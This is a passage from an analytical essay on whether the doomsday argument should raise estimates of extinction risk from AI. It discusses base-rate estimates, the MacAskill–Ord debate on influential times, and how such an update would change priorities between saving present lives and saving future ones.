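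Several critics would rather have no number at all. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but data don't support it. She was responding to Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the same estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher will assume it is an expert estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't base decisions on such forecasts.

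These objections also apply to arguments from birth rank, though they weren't aimed at them. Nobody has a track record of predicting the end of a species from its members' birth ranks either. And if a p(doom) of 10% has no real basis, the 99% that comes from multiplying its odds by 1,000 is no better founded.

### Base rates instead of birth rank

Researchers can base a prior on evidence from outside the hazard itself without using the doomsday argument. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from AI that surpasses humans in general by asking how often comparable events have turned out badly. He calls each set of comparable events a reference class, whereas in the doomsday argument a reference class is a set of observers.

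The table gives his estimates, based on five such comparisons, of extinction risk over fifty years. A sixth comparison, based on the share of resources that governments and corporations control, is relevant only to how much power AI might gain.

| Comparison | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
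| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other supposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.056% |

Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the comparisons. His averages range from about 0.03% to 4% because he uses both an arithmetic mean, which a few high estimates dominate, and a geometric mean, which gives much more weight to low ones. He estimates that AI will come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources.

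Much of the spread comes from deciding which animals count as relatively intelligent in the comparison with other species. Half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a high risk if AI is to us as we were to mammoths. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so he also divides the 50% by eight to get about 6%. Dividing it by all 450 primate species gives about 0.1%. The answer to the doomsday argument can similarly depend on who counts as an observer.

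Freitas-Groff knows that opponents can keep proposing rival comparisons forever, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis". He replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that a disagreement at least shows what you have to believe to get a high or a low number. His main reason for using base rates is that research on judgement has found that people forecast better when they start from how similar cases turned out and then adjust for the details. Psychologists have tested this by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but nobody can test the doomsday argument on species in the same way.

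The estimate from past inventions is the closest to the doomsday argument in form. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption for an unknown risk, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. If *n* threatening inventions have come and gone without killing everyone, the estimated risk from the next one is

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

Seven harmless inventions give about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%, which is close to the range he reports. The result depends almost entirely on how many inventions you think looked threatening beforehand.

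Someone might suspect that this estimate is too low, because we could never have counted an invention that killed everyone. Freitas-Groff mentions observation selection as a caveat about a different comparison, with asteroids and similar threats, saying that we may find ourselves in a world where natural risks are low relative to the ones people create. On Thomas's view, survival is ordinary evidence in both cases and neither estimate needs correcting.

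Freitas-Groff wants people to start from his base rates and then update on particular arguments about AI by estimating the odds ratio each one implies. Birth rank could supply one more ratio. The next table shows how that ratio would change the two ends of his range if AI were the only danger.

| Base rate | With Leslie's factor of 12.7 | With a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% | 9.1% |
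| 1 in 6 | 72% | 99.5% |

A base rate gives a prior that depends less on intuitions about AI, but anyone who accepts the doomsday argument would still have to update that prior.

### Rejecting the argument and not mentioning it

Leslie, Gott, Simpson, Wells and Turchin are among those who have used the doomsday argument to estimate how long humanity will last or how likely it is to die out from any cause. None of the estimates of AI risk that Beard and colleagues reviewed came from the argument. Leslie expected people who accept it to re-estimate the threats to humankind, but few seem to have published such a re-estimate for AI.

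More people have endorsed the doomsday argument than have used it to estimate the risk of extinction. This isn't surprising, since agreeing that an argument is sound takes much less work than making such an estimate. Leslie once named the philosophers J.J.C. Smart, Michael Lockwood and Alan Hájek and the physicists Werner Israel and Frank Tipler among its supporters.

Researchers who reject the argument do so for different reasons, and those reasons rule out different things. Bostrom argues that our situation doesn't meet the argument's conditions. This objection applies to any estimate of humanity's future, but it leaves him free to use other anthropic arguments. Olum argues that your existence favours larger populations, which removes the birth-rank update for everyone who accepts SIA. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen rejects the Carter–Leslie argument but defends a descendant of it,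 so his rejection doesn't give us reason to expect a long future. Northcott and Thomas object to letting the argument override what we know about the chances of extinction. Beard and colleagues consider the method poor but would still let it shape a prior.

Silence about the argument is harder to interpret. A forecaster who never mentions birth rank may accept SIA, may think like Northcott that evidence about AI settles the matter, or may not know the argument. Survey respondents usually have no space to say which, so it would be a mistake to count them all as critics or to assume that they have overlooked something. Turchin's count of supporters and critics has faults, but it includes only people whose positions he thought he could identify.

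If an estimator rejected the doomsday argument for a stated reason, a reader deciding whether to update that person's p(doom) can examine the reason and, if it seems wrong, apply the update to the published figure. If the estimator didn't mention the argument, the figure is probably based on hazards alone, but it could include a small adjustment for birth rank. Forecasters could remove this doubt by saying in one sentence whether they made the adjustment, as Bostrom did in 2002.

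## What accepting the update would mean for priorities

Raising p(doom) from 10% to 67% can make work on AI risk nearly seven times as important if the aim is to protect people who are alive now. If the aim is to protect the people who could live in a long future, the same update can make the work less important, because it makes a long future unlikely even if AI does no harm.

### Lives now and lives later

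In the four-future example, the birth-rank update raises the probability of AI extinction from 10% to 67% and lowers the probability of a long future from 82% to 0.66%. If AI doesn't end humanity, the probability of a long future falls from 91% before the update to 2% after it.

The table turns this into lives, assuming that 8 billion people are alive now and 117 billion have been born so far.

| | Before the update | After the update |
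|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 10% | 67% |
| Expected deaths among people alive now | 0.8 billion | 5.4 billion |
| Chance of a long future if AI doesn't end humanity | 91% | 2% |
| Expected future births if AI doesn't end humanity | 91 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Expected future births lost to AI | 9.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

The last row is the product of the first and fourth. Expected deaths rise nearly sevenfold, while the expected number of future lives at stake falls to about 15% of its earlier value.

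The sevenfold rise is slightly too high, because some people saved from AI would die in the other catastrophe. Even if that catastrophe came immediately afterwards and killed everyone, the expected number of people saved would still triple. The increase matters for anyone who gives future people little weight. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post, argues that without concern for future people, existential risks may not rank above global health or the risk of nuclear war. A p(doom) of 67% would make the case based on present people much stronger.

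*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) explains the fall in the last row without using birth rank. If the risk of extinction is high now and stays high indefinitely, we can't expect a very long future, so we lose the main reason to think that reducing the risk is enormously valuable. In the example, people who avoid extinction from AI still face a 57% chance of another catastrophe and a 41% chance of slow decline.

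### When the future stakes rise instead

The calculation assumes that preventing extinction from AI would not change the updated relative probabilities of the other futures. That assumption would suit a technical fix that makes AI safe and changes nothing else. But safe AI might also help people prevent pandemics, or the institutions that control AI might learn to control other technologies. If success with AI guaranteed a long future, the expected future lives at stake would rise from 10 trillion to 67 trillion, and AI risk would become more urgent for both aims.

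The result also depends on how probable other short futures are. If there were none, a ratio of 1,000 would raise the probability of AI extinction from 10% to 99.1%, and preventing it would always lead to a long future, so the stakes would rise nearly tenfold. But a combined prior of 0.7% on other short futures cancels that rise, and a higher prior makes the stakes fall.

A smaller likelihood ratio can reverse the result again. Applying Leslie's factor of 12.7 to all three short futures raises the probability of AI extinction to 41% and leaves a 45% chance of a long future if AI doesn't end humanity, which doubles the number of future lives at stake. With the example's priors, the update raises the stakes for any ratio up to about 47 and lowers them for any larger ratio. Someone who thinks the full update is correct if the doomsday argument works, but gives the argument only a 40% chance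 of working, should average the two figures in the table's last row. That gives 6.0 trillion lives at stake, a third less than before the update, even though their p(doom) has risen to 33%.

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that safety work removes a fixed share of the risk. If it instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the update doesn't make the work more urgent, even for the sake of people alive now. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of them whether the risk started at 10% or 67%. After the update, the same cut adds an expected 21 billion future births, down from 910 billion.

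In a forum comment, MacAskill questions whether AI risk is about losing the long future. He thinks AI would still spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity, so AI safety is about who guides that future. If those machines count as observers, the update divides the probability of a takeover by about 40, which also lowers the expected number of lives under the wrong guidance.

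### Escaping the forecast by giving up influence

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen leans towards avoiding the conclusion of his argument from importance by doubting that we can affect the long-run future. He suggests that the effects of anything we do may be lost in complex networks and sluggish institutions, leaving us as powerless as "a herd of triceratops glimpsing the Chicxulub asteroid".

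Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. Anyone who can make even that much difference is still extraordinarily important. To escape the conclusion that we are this important, we would have to be almost entirely powerless to reduce the risk, so a modest loss of confidence in our ability to do so wouldn't be enough.

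The claim that we can't change the probability of extinction avoids the forecast, but it weakens the case for working on AI more than the forecast does. In the example, accepting the forecast cuts the future lives at stake to about a seventh but strengthens the reason to protect people alive now. If we can't change the probability of extinction, we can't protect them either. Mogensen isn't sure whether work on extinction risk would still rank highly.

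It also works only against the argument from importance. Powerless people have early birth ranks too, so someone who accepts the Carter–Leslie update would still have to expect early extinction.

### MacAskill and Ord on influential times

MacAskill gives a different reason to doubt our influence, which he defines as the good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Under SSA, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. By comparison, he says, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3.

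He accepts SIA, so he doesn't think our birth rank is evidence for a shorter future. But SIA doesn't settle whether we would be among the most influential people in a long future.

If we probably aren't living at the most influential time in history, altruists have a reason to save their money for people who will be. At a real return of 5% a year, the money would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, and the people who received it would know more about how to use it. MacAskill points out that an educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and could have done nothing about an asteroid. In his earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, but he thought even 0.1% might justify spending significant resources as if it were.

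Saving looks much worse to someone who accepts the birth-rank update. Over ten years, a 5% annual return adds 63% to a fund. But if AI has a 67% chance of ending humanity in that time, the expected amount anyone will be alive to spend is about half the original sum.

Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior. Extinction, or a permanent takeover by one set of values, can happen only once and rules out later turning points. Ord therefore thinks the prior probability of such an event should decline as we look further into the future. He applies a standard rule for events that haven't happened yet. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 for this century, depending on the version. But Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever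 lived are alive now, which raises the chance to 5% or 2.5%, and he thinks the evidence could easily take it above 10%.

MacAskill answered that the result depends on when you start counting, for example at the origin of our species or at the Industrial Revolution. He also applied the rule to a history with only three people and found that their chances of being the most influential person add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord agreed that his rule doesn't suit questions such as who is the strongest person ever, but he maintained that the prior should decline over time. Ord seems right about events that can happen only once, and extinction is the clearest example.

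Ord mentions that Gott's version of the doomsday argument leads to the same kind of prior. Someone who starts from Ord's 5% has therefore already taken our position in history into account, and should not update on birth rank as well.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill built a huge future into the claim he was testing, while people who call our time decisive usually mean that humanity may not have one. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is the average of 1/*N* over possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*. A 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last makes this chance at least 1 in 77,000, compared with MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion for a future with a trillion trillion people.

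MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reason from the details of a situation had made better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI than people who assume that broad trends will continue. He now thinks the next five or ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This reason is based on evidence about AI rather than on birth rank.

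### Can we do anything about it?

Bostrom argues in his FAQ that even if birth rank makes extinction likely, countermeasures would still lower the risk. He is answering a common fatalistic reaction to the doomsday argument, that trying to prevent extinction seems to have little point. He adds that Leslie wrote his book partly in the hope that people would work harder to prevent disasters. Fatalism follows only if you leave out the prior, as Gott does, because no safety measure can then change the forecast.

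In the Carter–Leslie version of the argument, a safety measure changes the prior. Suppose a programme halves the hazard-based estimate of AI extinction from 10% to 5% and adds the other five percentage points to the probability of a long future. The updated probability of AI extinction then falls from 67% to 51%. That is still frightening, but the programme has roughly halved the odds of AI extinction, from about 2 to 1 to about even.

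Delaying extinction is worth even more to people alive now than these figures suggest. Our birth rank is hardly any stronger evidence for extinction in 2035 than for extinction in 2125, so it gives us almost no reason to expect attempts to postpone a catastrophe to fail. A ninety-year delay would let most people alive today live out their lives.

A policy can lower the updated estimate without making anyone safer. If people decided to have far fewer children, and the prior probability of slow decline rose from 5% to 50% while that of a long future fell by the same amount, the estimate for AI would fall from 67% to about 30%, even if AI systems stayed the same. Turchin discusses an example from Bostrom in which a powerful world government called UN++ learns that a disaster short of extinction may be coming and resolves to multiply the population by ten if it happens. Our early birth rank then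 makes the disaster about ten times less likely, although nobody has addressed its cause. Turchin sees no practical use for such schemes.

### Turchin's strategies

Turchin prefers to work on universal risks, meaning dangers that could end any civilisation. The idea comes from the universal doomsday argument of Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin. If most civilisations die early, the cause is probably something they have in common rather than an accident of Earth's history. Turchin's list starts with AI and also includes dangerous technologies that smaller and smaller groups can use, population growth that exhausts resources, and the tendency of complex systems to collapse without warning.

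Turchin also considers choosing a plan at random. If something kills every civilisation, it has presumably killed those that followed the most sensible plan, so an arbitrary plan might do better. But choosing plans at random might itself be what kills civilisations. He therefore suggests first tossing a coin to decide whether to try a random plan or the one with the best expected result.

Turchin thinks preventing universal risks is the most reasonable of these options, because it makes survival more likely even if the doomsday argument is false. This is a good reason, but it also means the proposal depends little on the argument, since people who have never heard of birth rank can see that AI and engineered diseases are dangerous. Turchin's test counts against spending on purely local dangers, such as one particular asteroid. It doesn't help much with the choice between AI and engineered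 diseases, since any technological civilisation could presumably develop both.

### AI or another danger?

Updating on birth rank hardly changes how likely AI extinction is relative to another catastrophe. It can have a larger effect on the number of future lives at stake in each, but the direction of that effect depends on what would happen after people prevented the other catastrophe. The table shows how many times more future lives are at stake in AI risk than in the other catastrophe.

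| If people prevent the other catastrophe | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI may still end humanity | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| The danger from AI has already passed | 3.2 | 1.6 |

In the first row, preventing a pandemic does little for humanity's long-term future, because AI will probably end humanity anyway. In the second row, the pandemic is one of the last obstacles to that future. We can't tell from birth rank which row we are in, because that depends on when each danger arrives and whether the danger from AI ever passes.

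Birth rank is also not evidence about what a given sum of money can achieve. Suppose a programme against pandemics would remove a tenth of the other risk, while an AI programme at the same price would remove a hundredth of the AI risk. Before the update, the pandemic programme would save three times as many of the people now alive as the AI programme would. After the update, with p(doom) at 67%, it would still save 2.8 times as many.
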